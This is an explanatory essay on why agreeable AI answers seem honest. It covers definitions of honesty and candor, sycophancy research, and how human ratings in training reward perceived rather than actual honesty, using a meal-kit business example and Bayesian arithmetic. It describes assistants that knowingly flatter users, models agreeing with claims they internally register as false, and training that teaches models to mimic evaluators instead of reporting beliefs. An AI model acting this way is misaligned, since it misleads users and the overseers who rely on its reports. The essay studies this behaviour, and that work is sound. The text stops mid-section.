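# Why agreeable AI answers seem honest, and what that means for training honest models

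## What is the difference between an honest answer and one that seems honest?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language from vast amounts of text. Developers then refine the models' behavior, in part by asking people which answers they prefer. Developers want the assistants to be honest, but the people judging the answers cannot easily tell which ones are, because they can see what a model wrote but not whether the model believes it.

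Suppose a user asks two assistants to review a plan for a meal-kit company. The plan budgets $60 of advertising to win each customer, and the average customer brings in $40 before cancelling. The first assistant points out that the company would lose $20 per customer, so growth would increase its losses. The second promises to be blunt, says most people lack the nerve to try something like this, and tells the user to go ahead. If both assistants had worked out the $20 loss, only the first answer is honest. But the second sounds just as frank, and a user who loves the plan may think it the franker of the two.

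Honesty, truthfulness, candor and perceived honesty are easy to confuse. Honesty is saying what one believes and not trying to create beliefs one thinks are false. Truthfulness is saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Candor is volunteering what one thinks, including what the listener may not want to hear. Perceived honesty is how honest a listener judges a speaker or an answer to be, so it depends on the listener as much as on the speaker. The second assistant's reply is an example of false candor, which means sounding frank while telling listeners what they want to hear.

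An answer can be honest without being truthful or candid, and it can be truthful without being honest. If the first assistant had misread the $40 as $80, it would have called the plan profitable in good faith, which is honest but untruthful. An assistant that knows about the loss could reply that several meal-kit companies have raised large sums from investors. That may be true, but it is dishonest if the assistant mentions it to make the plan look sound. An assistant told to fix the spelling could do only that, which would be honest and truthful but not candid. Or it could say the plan is worthless because nobody buys meal kits, knowing that people do, and its harshness might persuade the user that it was speaking its mind. Candor requires honesty, since nobody can volunteer an opinion they do not hold, but an assistant can sound candid without being honest. A listener may judge any of these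 answers honest.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system is "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. A system that never states anything trivially meets the definitions of truthful and honest, which is one reason developers also have to ask for useful answers. This definition of honesty is narrower than the everyday idea. The remark about investors satisfies it, and Evans and colleagues deal with misleading truths separately, under what they call broad truthfulness.

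### What it means for a model to believe something

Readers can check with a calculator whether the meal-kit plan loses money, but they can't tell from the two replies what either assistant had concluded about it. People have the same trouble with one another, but with a language model we first have to ask whether it has beliefs at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can sometimes find out from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true, but calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when they can't.

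Most researchers avoid this problem by looking at behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no pressure to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. Researchers can then compare that belief with what the model states under pressure. Evans and colleagues propose a somewhat stricter standard, in which the beliefs ascribed to a system should predict what it does when it acts competently and also correspond to the computations that produce the behavior.

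This distinction makes sense only if a language model behaves consistently enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for 16 responses in different forms, some of them probability judgments and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. From one group of responses, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions generally put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse.

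That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for something in the stronger models, though Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept every number and still deny that it is belief. They also found that, in the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the full procedure's predictive power. Asking may not always be enough, though, because these were impersonal problems, without a user hoping for a particular answer.

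In another experiment, they had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write before answering. So a model may hold a belief only at a particular point in a particular conversation, rather than in general. The user's messages are part of that conversation, and they may change what the model believes as well as what it is willing to say.

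### Competing definitions of an honest model

Researchers disagree about what makes a model honest. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) describes a split between work that equates honesty with factual accuracy and work that stresses openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic included both in an influential early definition, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Under their definition, an honest assistant should give accurate information, be right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and be honest about its own abilities. They also worried that a model that imitates its training data might present an "honest-seeming facade", for example by implying that it can book a flight.

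Later definitions differ. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires self-knowledge, meaning that the model recognizes what it does and does not know, and self-expression, meaning that it faithfully conveys what it knows. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) requires self-knowledge, an absence of deception, and consistency, so an honest model should not change its answer because someone reworded the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, describes a model that "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and does not tell even white lies. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) uses a much narrower test that covers only explicit claims that conflict with the model's own judgment when it makes them, and so excludes omissions, hints and overconfidence.

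The choice of definition affects which answers count as honest. The assistant that misread $40 as $80 falls short of the accuracy that Askell and colleagues ask for, but it did nothing dishonest by the rule in *Truthful AI*. The assistant that answered with a true but misleading remark about investors passes the test in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, since it never said anything it disbelieved. Ren and colleagues point out that if honesty includes accuracy, a model that knows more will score as more honest, even if it is just as ready to say things it disbelieves. Separating the two avoids this problem but requires some account of the model's beliefs. A narrow definition is easier to test, but it misses a good deal of ordinary deception.

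### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the evidence or the model's own assessment supports. Dictionaries, several of which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compares, define the word more narrowly as insincere praise of the powerful for personal gain. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to using the term for language models at all, arguing that they have no interests to advance. That objection is fair under the dictionary definition, but most recent research avoids it by treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assuming nothing about motive, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues explain in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026).

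Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviors into two main forms. One is agreement with the user's position, as when an assistant accepts that the meal-kit plan makes money. The other is validation of the person, as when it praises the user's courage. Both can be explicit or work through tone, framing and omission. Most of the papers (44) covered open agreement with checkable claims, while only 12 covered explicit praise of a user's traits or abilities. The team also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts agreed much less about which behaviors count as sycophancy, especially when a model defers to the person by softening its feedback or avoiding criticism.

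*Pander Score* (2026) defines sycophantic agreement with a claim as support that follows the user's apparent stance, beyond any effect of new evidence the user has given. Detecting it requires knowing what the model would have told a user with the opposite opinion. Someone reading a single reply can't make that comparison, so the sycophancy can be as hidden from them as what the model believes.

Validation is harder to identify because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. On open-ended personal questions, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76 percent of their replies, compared with 22 percent for human advice-givers. On posts from a Reddit forum where people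 ask whether they behaved badly, the models cleared the writer in 42 percent of the cases where the forum had found fault.

That validation may not all be sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) shows that the validation measure from Cheng and colleagues flags any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. For example, the first assistant could have said it understood how much work had gone into the plan, then explained the loss. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) would not count that reply as sycophantic, because it requires a cue from the user, a shift toward that cue, and some loss of epistemic integrity, and empathy alone does not involve such a loss. The models' higher rate of validation is therefore weaker evidence of sycophancy than the Reddit result, where their verdicts went against a human consensus.

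Chern and colleagues classify sycophancy as deception, and that is right for the second assistant, which had worked out the loss. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models may often agree with a user's false claim because they give the user's word too much weight as evidence. They took factual questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a user's endorsement of a wrong option. In one condition they told the model that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The user's claim changed the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The same false claim swayed the models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. If the user's word really changes what the model believes, its agreement is mistaken but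 honest by most of the definitions above.

Evidence from inside models partly conflicts with this. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple arithmetic and factual claims whose correct answers the models demonstrably knew. They compared the models' internal activity when agreeing with true claims and with false ones. The two were nearly the same in early layers but almost perfectly distinguishable by the middle layers, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken either kind of agreement with little effect on the other. So a model can echo "18 − 12 = 5" while its internal activity still distinguishes this from agreement with a correct sum. That looks more like saying what one does not believe, although Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the link to honesty open. The two findings may both be right. A user's word could plausibly shift a model's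 view on a hard exam question but not on a subtraction, even though the resulting agreement looks the same to a reader.

### How ratings enter training

People's judgments of answers shape models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method has three steps.

1. Developers collect ratings. Askell and colleagues, for instance, showed people two responses side by side and typically asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. Anyone whose judgment feeds into training in this way is a rater, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.
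2. They fit a reward model to those ratings. This is a second model, whose job is to predict how highly people would rate an answer that nobody has rated yet.
3. They train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

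A rater asked to pick the more honest answer can only pick the one that seems more honest. The reward model then learns to predict that impression, and the policy learns to produce it. None of these three steps uses the policy's beliefs as an input. This would do no harm if answers seemed honest exactly when they were. The central question is what a model learns from training on perceived honesty when it differs from actual honesty.

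*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) answers this question mathematically for an idealized case. It counts an answer as honest if it reports whatever is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is correct, the model may learn either to report whether the code works or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both habits score perfectly until the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that such feedback cannot guarantee the honest habit when the training method has no preference among equally capable models. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn, every sufficiently capable model ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgments.

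Real training does not produce the perfect optimizers assumed in the proof, and the theorem does not establish which mistakes human raters make. But if raters tend to find agreeable answers more honest, a model would easily learn that pattern, because users often state their opinion in the question.

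## Do people rate agreeable AI answers as more honest?

People seem to trust a chatbot more when it takes their side than when it tells them they are wrong. It is less clear whether they also think it is more honest, because researchers have rarely asked. Most experiments measure related judgments, such as trust, objectivity, bias or the quality of the answer. They also tend to compare agreement with outright disapproval, so people may be marking down the disapproval as much as they are rewarding the agreement.

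### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Several of them had also worked on the study of how models protect a user's "face". For this paper, they ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how such validation affects the person who receives it. They preregistered all three, committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

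Two of the experiments used vignettes. Each participant read one of four everyday disputes adapted from the Reddit forum used in the earlier study, and imagined being the person who had posted it. The disputes were about relatives, household responsibilities, children and social expectations. Reddit users had found the poster at fault in all four, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either a reply that cleared them, as GPT-4o had, or a reply rewritten in the same style to reach Reddit's verdict. They did not know what Reddit had decided.

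In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers built two versions of the chatbot from GPT-4o, instructing one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving version behaved much like ordinary commercial models, which endorsed the users' actions about as often when given the same conversations.

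Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot they had encountered. The approving chatbot scored higher than the disapproving one on every measure. The table shows how much higher it scored in the first vignette experiment, which had 804 participants, and in the live chat.

| Rating | Vignettes | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (belief in the system's integrity) | 6% | 9% |
| Performance trust (belief in its capability) | 6% | 8% |
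| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% | 13% |

These differences were modest but consistent. In the live chat, approval raised moral trust by an estimated 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.68). None of the personal traits the researchers examined, including age, personality and attitudes toward AI, significantly changed the effect on trust.

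The approval had a larger effect on how people saw themselves. After the live chat, participants who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. In the vignettes, where Reddit users had found them at fault, they rated themselves 62 percent more in the right. So people gave higher trust ratings to the adviser that had moved them further from the outside consensus.

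### What the moral trust scale measures

The trust ratings come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire psychologists developed to study how people trust robots. According to a preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), six items measure moral trust: "is moral", "is truthful", "is considerate", "has integrity", "is genuine" and "has goodwill". Another four measure performance trust, covering whether the system is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous.

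Only "is truthful" and "is genuine" are directly about honesty, though "has integrity" comes close. Ratings on the other three items could rise for different reasons. People will find a chatbot that defends their conduct more considerate than one that condemns it, and they may call a system moral because it shares their moral judgment. Cheng and colleagues report the six items as a single composite score, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the honesty items.

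The 0.45-point rise in the composite is compatible with a clear increase in perceived honesty and also, less plausibly, with none. If the composite is a plain average of the six ratings, and the three items closest to honesty had not moved, the other three would have had to rise by 0.9 points on average. That would be a big change, but it is possible, since participants' ratings of their own rightness rose by about a point in the same experiment.

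The performance trust ratings make the second possibility less likely. They cover traits such as being "meticulous", which have nothing to do with kindness, yet performance trust rose by 0.43 points in the live chat, almost exactly as much as moral trust. Participants seem to have formed a better impression of the approving chatbot in general, and it would be odd if they thought it more dependable but no more truthful. But the finding is weak evidence about honesty in particular, because it suggests that people who feel well treated by a chatbot rate it higher on most things.

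The effect of agreement also seemed to depend on tone. In the first vignette experiment, half of the participants got a plain, machine-like reply and half got one written like a message from a close friend. Agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was plain, but the estimates imply hardly any increase when it was friendly. Perhaps a friendly critic already seems well-meaning, so agreement adds little. That would suggest the scale was partly measuring goodwill. However, the difference between the two styles was barely statistically significant, so it may not replicate.

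The second vignette experiment, with 801 people, tested whether it matters who gives the advice. Every participant read an AI-written reply, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. Labeling the reply as human raised moral trust by 1.09 points, while agreement raised it by 0.68 points. The words were the same under both labels, so participants' judgments of integrity depended heavily on who they believed had written the reply.

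Lower trust in the AI did not protect people from its influence. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made participants about equally confident that they were in the right under either label. Warnings may also do little to reduce this influence. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how far it swayed them. A trust rating is therefore a poor guide to how much an answer has affected someone's beliefs, even when it fairly reflects their opinion of the source.

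### Objectivity and bias

Some people turn to a chatbot for an impartial view that friends may be unable to give. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the second vignette experiment how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective, making them surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Perceived objectivity did not significantly change the effect on trust. The researchers measured these impressions rather than assigning them, so participants may have called the advice objective because it had convinced them.

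Cheng and colleagues also write that participants frequently described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their preprint, they had GPT-4o search participants' written reflections for mentions of the AI being objective or unbiased. It found them in 7 percent of the reflections on the sycophantic chatbot and 8 percent of those on the disapproving chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

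Neither chatbot in the live chat was objective, because the researchers had instructed both to reach a fixed verdict whatever the user told them. Yet people praised the objectivity of both about equally often. This fits a general belief that machines are neutral better than it fits a belief that agreeable machines are especially neutral. However, the measure is weak because it counts only people who brought up objectivity unprompted, and someone can find a chatbot fair without thinking to mention it.

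Agreement seems to matter more when researchers ask about bias directly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss polarized political issues with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though both took a side. The sycophantic conversations also left people with more extreme views and greater certainty in them.

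This is probably the clearest sign that agreement affects judgments close to honesty. People who accuse a source of bias usually suspect it of selecting or shading the facts, which is one way of being dishonest. But bias and dishonesty don't always occur together. A campaign volunteer may sincerely believe every word of a one-sided speech, and a chatbot could give both sides equal space while misreporting what it had concluded. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* includes a direct question on how objective the chatbot's responses seemed, from 1 to 7, alongside the moral trust scale, but even that question is about impartiality rather than sincerity.

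Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), points the opposite way. In it, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic chatbot, mostly saying that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that their choice had given the most objective advice.

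So at least some people treat a willingness to disagree as a sign of objectivity, and many of those who prefer a sycophantic chatbot have reasons largely unrelated to its honesty. Each person explained only their own choice, so the result does not show that everyone in the experiment considered the challenging chatbot more objective. People who care a lot about objectivity may have been the ones who chose to be challenged.

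The difference in topic may explain part of the conflict with Rathje and colleagues' findings. People who hear the other side's arguments on a polarized political issue can easily explain them by assuming the speaker is partisan. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a difficult situation at work may have no such explanation for its doubts, and may have asked in order to hear them. In both experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbots to disagree, so neither tested how people react when a model disagrees because the evidence is against them.

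### The missing neutral answer

When an approving chatbot scores higher than a disapproving one, people may be rewarding approval or punishing disapproval. Cheng and colleagues could not separate these explanations because their experiments had no neutral condition. They had considered one, but found that people often read neutral replies as approving. Someone who describes what they did and gets practical suggestions but no objection may reasonably assume that the adviser sees nothing wrong with it.

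The live chat is also hard to interpret because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either party might have a case. A chatbot instructed to call the user's conduct unjustified would therefore often have been unfair, and participants who trusted it less may have been right. The vignettes are a better test in this respect, because the disapproving reply matched outside readers' verdict. Approval still raised moral trust by 6 percent. But the participants were only imagining themselves in the situation, which may have given them less reason to resent criticism.

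Ibrahim and colleagues worked harder to create a neutral chatbot. Because language models tend to validate users by default, the researchers had one model write a reply and then removed any remaining approval in a second step. They gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and formatting. In one experiment, 391 people described a personal situation, discussed it with the sycophantic or the neutral version, and rated the support they had received. The sycophantic version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support, 0.73 higher on recognition of the person's strengths, and 0.39 higher on giving people certainty about what to do next.

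People noticed more warmth and reassurance when the adviser agreed with them, but there was no significant difference in informational support, which covered practical advice and new perspectives. Of the four kinds of support, this is the closest to whether an adviser tells people what they need to know. Participants did not rate honesty, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect on it. Still, if agreement made an adviser seem much more truthful, one might expect people to value its information more as well.

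The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether the appeal wears off. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, while a control group had none. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. Over the three weeks, people did not learn to discount the validation. Throughout the study, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, rated the conversations as more helpful and said they were more likely to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over time, although the chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions.

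### Trust in a more accurate assistant

People say they want the truth from AI. In one international survey, by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined whether an assistant that cares more about accuracy also earns more trust. They created four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini, which they call personas:

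- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it.
- The baseline persona had no added instructions, so it behaved like the ordinary model.
- The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user first and voiced any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona agreed even against its own knowledge and gave way whenever the user pushed back.

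Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common human falsehoods. After each answer, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative one. The objective persona's final answer was correct in 81.9 percent of cases, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline, 44.7 percent for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7 percent for the hard-sycophantic one. On a general knowledge test without user pressure, all four scored between 53 and 54.4 percent. The instructions changed how readily the model yielded to pressure but had little effect on its basic knowledge.

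The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the personas. Each person was to discuss three policy questions with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they "trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM". The average was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. The objective persona also scored lowest for respect (3.66, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona) and for satisfaction.

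So the version that best resisted pressure to give false answers earned less trust than the ordinary model. This doesn't show that people preferred false answers, because the participants never saw the TruthfulQA questions. They discussed matters of opinion, on which no persona could be simply right or wrong, and had little chance to learn which one was more reliable. An assistant may also earn trust by being correct over months of use, and three short discussions leave no time for that.

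The experiment also cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant disagreed, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. They told the objective persona to be respectful, but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. A brusque reply can lower a person's trust whatever position it takes. They also told the objective persona to admit uncertainty, with phrases such as "I am not certain, but...", and told the sycophantic personas to sound confident. Participants may have taken honest admissions of doubt as a reason to rely less on the information. That would be sensible, since they were asked about the information and reasoning, not the assistant's sincerity.

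The sycophantic personas, though more agreeable than the baseline, did not earn more trust. The baseline had the highest average for trust, and neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from it. Naveed and Fain report a significant gap in trust only between the baseline and the objective persona, which was less agreeable and less trusted. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic. In a test based on survey questions about language research, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, while a model that ignored the user would average about 50 percent.

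### When more agreement does not help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar in a much larger experiment. They gave 1,510 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and an investment fund, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Each participant went through all three conditions several times, without knowing that the chatbots had different instructions.

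On average, 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77 percent, and the chatbot became more agreeable and more flattering in every task. People liked this version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

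These effects are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, well over twice the drop caused by the added sycophancy. Still, more sycophancy did not raise ratings, even though the sample was large enough to detect very small differences. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have brought their models close to the amount of validation that users like best. They also compared their chatbots with 54 other models and found none as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction, so the experiment tested a degree of agreement that people do not normally encounter.

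The more sycophantic chatbot's lower usefulness rating may have been accurate. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic version seems to have helped less, although the difference was not always significant. It also left people more certain of their choices. With money at stake, people may notice that a chatbot is only repeating their own reasons, which could explain the slightly lower rating.

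These findings contradict the trust results from Cheng and colleagues less directly than they first appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about usefulness and enjoyment, and a person can find an adviser sincere but unhelpful. They also compared an agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one, with no version that told people they were wrong. Their tasks rarely touched on anyone's character, and learning that a different investment would pay better is less painful than learning that one has treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego.

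One reasonable interpretation of the four sets of experiments is that people judge a chatbot against the agreeableness they are used to. The disapproving chatbot in the conflict studies, the objective persona and the neutral chatbot were less validating than an ordinary model, and people responded less warmly to each. The hard-sycophantic persona and the more sycophantic adviser were more agreeable than an ordinary model, but people did not respond more warmly to them. No experiment has tested whether this pattern holds for perceived honesty. The form of agreement probably matters too, since Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement without flattery increased trust.

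### Whether users notice sycophancy

People have to recognize sycophancy before they can rate it as less honest. In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the answers matched the instructions the researchers had given each version. So people can tell that a chatbot is agreeing with them, at least when asked. But a single conversation does not show whether it would also have agreed with the opposite view, so they may suppose that it agrees because they are right.

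This confusion can be harmful when the user is wrong. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2026), *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which sycophantic assistance made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Novices struggle to detect false agreement because they lack the knowledge that would expose it. The owner of the meal-kit company could catch the second assistant's dishonesty by subtracting, but someone who misunderstands how a piece of software works has no such simple check.

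Outside the laboratory, some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic, and their reactions vary. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9.5 percent of the discussions expressed serious concerns, for example that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts, while about 10 percent were positive. Only 1.3 percent reported a problem with trust. One user wrote that the chatbot's sycophancy had left them "deeply convinced that my project would be successful," and that they recognized the flattery only later. These discussions show that people can stop seeing a chatbot as honest once they decide its agreement was automatic, but not how common this is among ordinary users, because they include only people who chose to discuss the subject.

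All four sets of experiments used participants recruited online in the United States, and three involved brief interactions. The policy discussions averaged about three and a half exchanges, and the conversations about decisions lasted at most four minutes. Cheng and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in cultures with different social norms. Agreement might seem merely polite to people who expect advisers to be deferential, and it might arouse suspicion sooner among people who value bluntness.

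Raters who help train models often compare two answers to the same question, whereas Cheng and colleagues and Naveed and Fain showed each participant only one kind of chatbot. An agreeable answer may look less impressive beside one that points out a serious mistake. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, most still chose the sycophantic one, but mainly because they felt it understood them. Raters might therefore choose differently depending on whether they are asked which answer they like better or which they think is more honest. No experiment described here asked people both questions about the same pair of answers.

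## Why might a reasonable listener trust a source that agrees?

Even a listener with no vanity might trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them. People often have to judge a source whose reports they cannot check, and their own beliefs may be the best test they have. If a new doctor tells a patient that smoking is harmless, the patient should doubt the doctor before doubting the evidence about smoking.

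The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a theory of media bias on this idea in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers in their theory don't know how accurate a newspaper is. They use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and so think better of a newspaper whose reports match what they expected. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore have a reason to slant their reports toward what readers already believe, even though none of these readers wants to be flattered. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

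### Agreement as evidence of quality

A simplified example shows how the inference works. Suppose the owner of the meal-kit company has good reason to be 80 percent sure that vegetarian boxes would sell. She asks an assistant she has never used before, which she thinks is equally likely to be good or poor. A good assistant would be right 90 percent of the time, and a poor one 50 percent.

A good assistant can agree with her in two ways. The boxes would sell and it gets this right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or they would not sell and it gets this wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. So a good assistant agrees with her 74 percent of the time, while a poor one agrees 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the assistant agrees:

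P(good | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60

Agreement raises the probability that the assistant is good from 0.50 to 0.60. If the assistant disagrees, the same calculation with 0.26 in place of 0.74 gives 0.34.

The surer she is, the larger the effect. If she were 95 percent sure, agreement would raise the probability to 0.63 and disagreement would lower it to 0.22. If she had no idea whether the boxes would sell, agreement would not change the probability, because a good assistant would agree with her guess only half the time.

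It also matters whether the listener's confidence is well founded. Suppose only 20 percent of the things she is 80 percent sure about are true. A good assistant would then agree with her just 26 percent of the time, while a coin flip would match her view half the time. By the same reasoning, she would usually end up preferring the coin.

Both assistants in this example say what they think, so the owner is learning about their accuracy rather than their honesty. But the same arithmetic applies to honesty if she assumes a dishonest source has its own agenda, like a consultant secretly paid by a food supplier. If such a source is as likely to contradict her as to agree, she should take agreement as a sign that her adviser is honest and well informed.

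People seem to reason roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate the reliability of fictional people from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after hearing each one make a claim. One character, for instance, recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. In the first experiment, with 131 people, an expected claim raised the rating by 0.45 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. In a replication with 79 people, expected claims again raised the rating, this time by 0.51. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, a result too uncertain to count for or against the theory.

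These participants heard human speakers make claims that most people would find plausible or implausible. The experiments show that listeners use what they already believe to judge a source, even when their pride isn't involved, but not how much of the extra trust in agreeable chatbots comes from this way of judging.

### The incentive to slant

A good assistant's research might suggest that vegetarian boxes would not sell. Even allowing for the owner's confidence that they would, the probability that she is wrong is 0.69. Telling her that she is probably wrong would lower the assistant's reputation with her to 0.34, while agreeing would raise it to 0.60. If developers train the assistant to earn her trust before anyone knows how the boxes sell, they are training it to agree. A poor assistant has even less reason to disagree, because its findings are uninformative and her belief is the best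 guess available.

Human experts respond to similar incentives. *Looking into crystal balls* (Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which reporters cared about their reputation with evaluators. Misreporting was widespread, even where the theory allowed for honest reporting. Reporters were more truthful when the facts were more uncertain, which fits the arithmetic above, because a source has little to pander to when the listener has no strong expectation. Thaler (2025) found in another experiment that rewarding people for seeming truthful led them to tailor false reports to their audience's political beliefs.

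Competition between sources might remove this incentive. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge choosing between two chatbots, one that knows the answer and one that is guessing. Each is rewarded only for being chosen. The judge has imperfect information of her own, which lets her rule out certain answers. In the outcome that is best for the judge, the informed chatbot always tells the truth, though the uninformed one may still shift its guesses toward what she is likely to find plausible.

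This result holds only if, when both answers pass her check, the judge favors the more extreme one, which had seemed less likely to pass. If she chooses at random instead, the incentive to pander returns. Real raters may well favor the answer they expected. The judge in the model also keeps her information to herself, whereas a user who reveals an opinion gives a guessing chatbot something to match.

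### A source that always agrees

So far, the owner has considered only assistants whose answers do not depend on her opinion. Now add a flatterer, which agrees with whatever she believes, and suppose that good assistants, poor assistants and flatterers are equally common. The probability that hers is good starts at 0.33. If it agrees:

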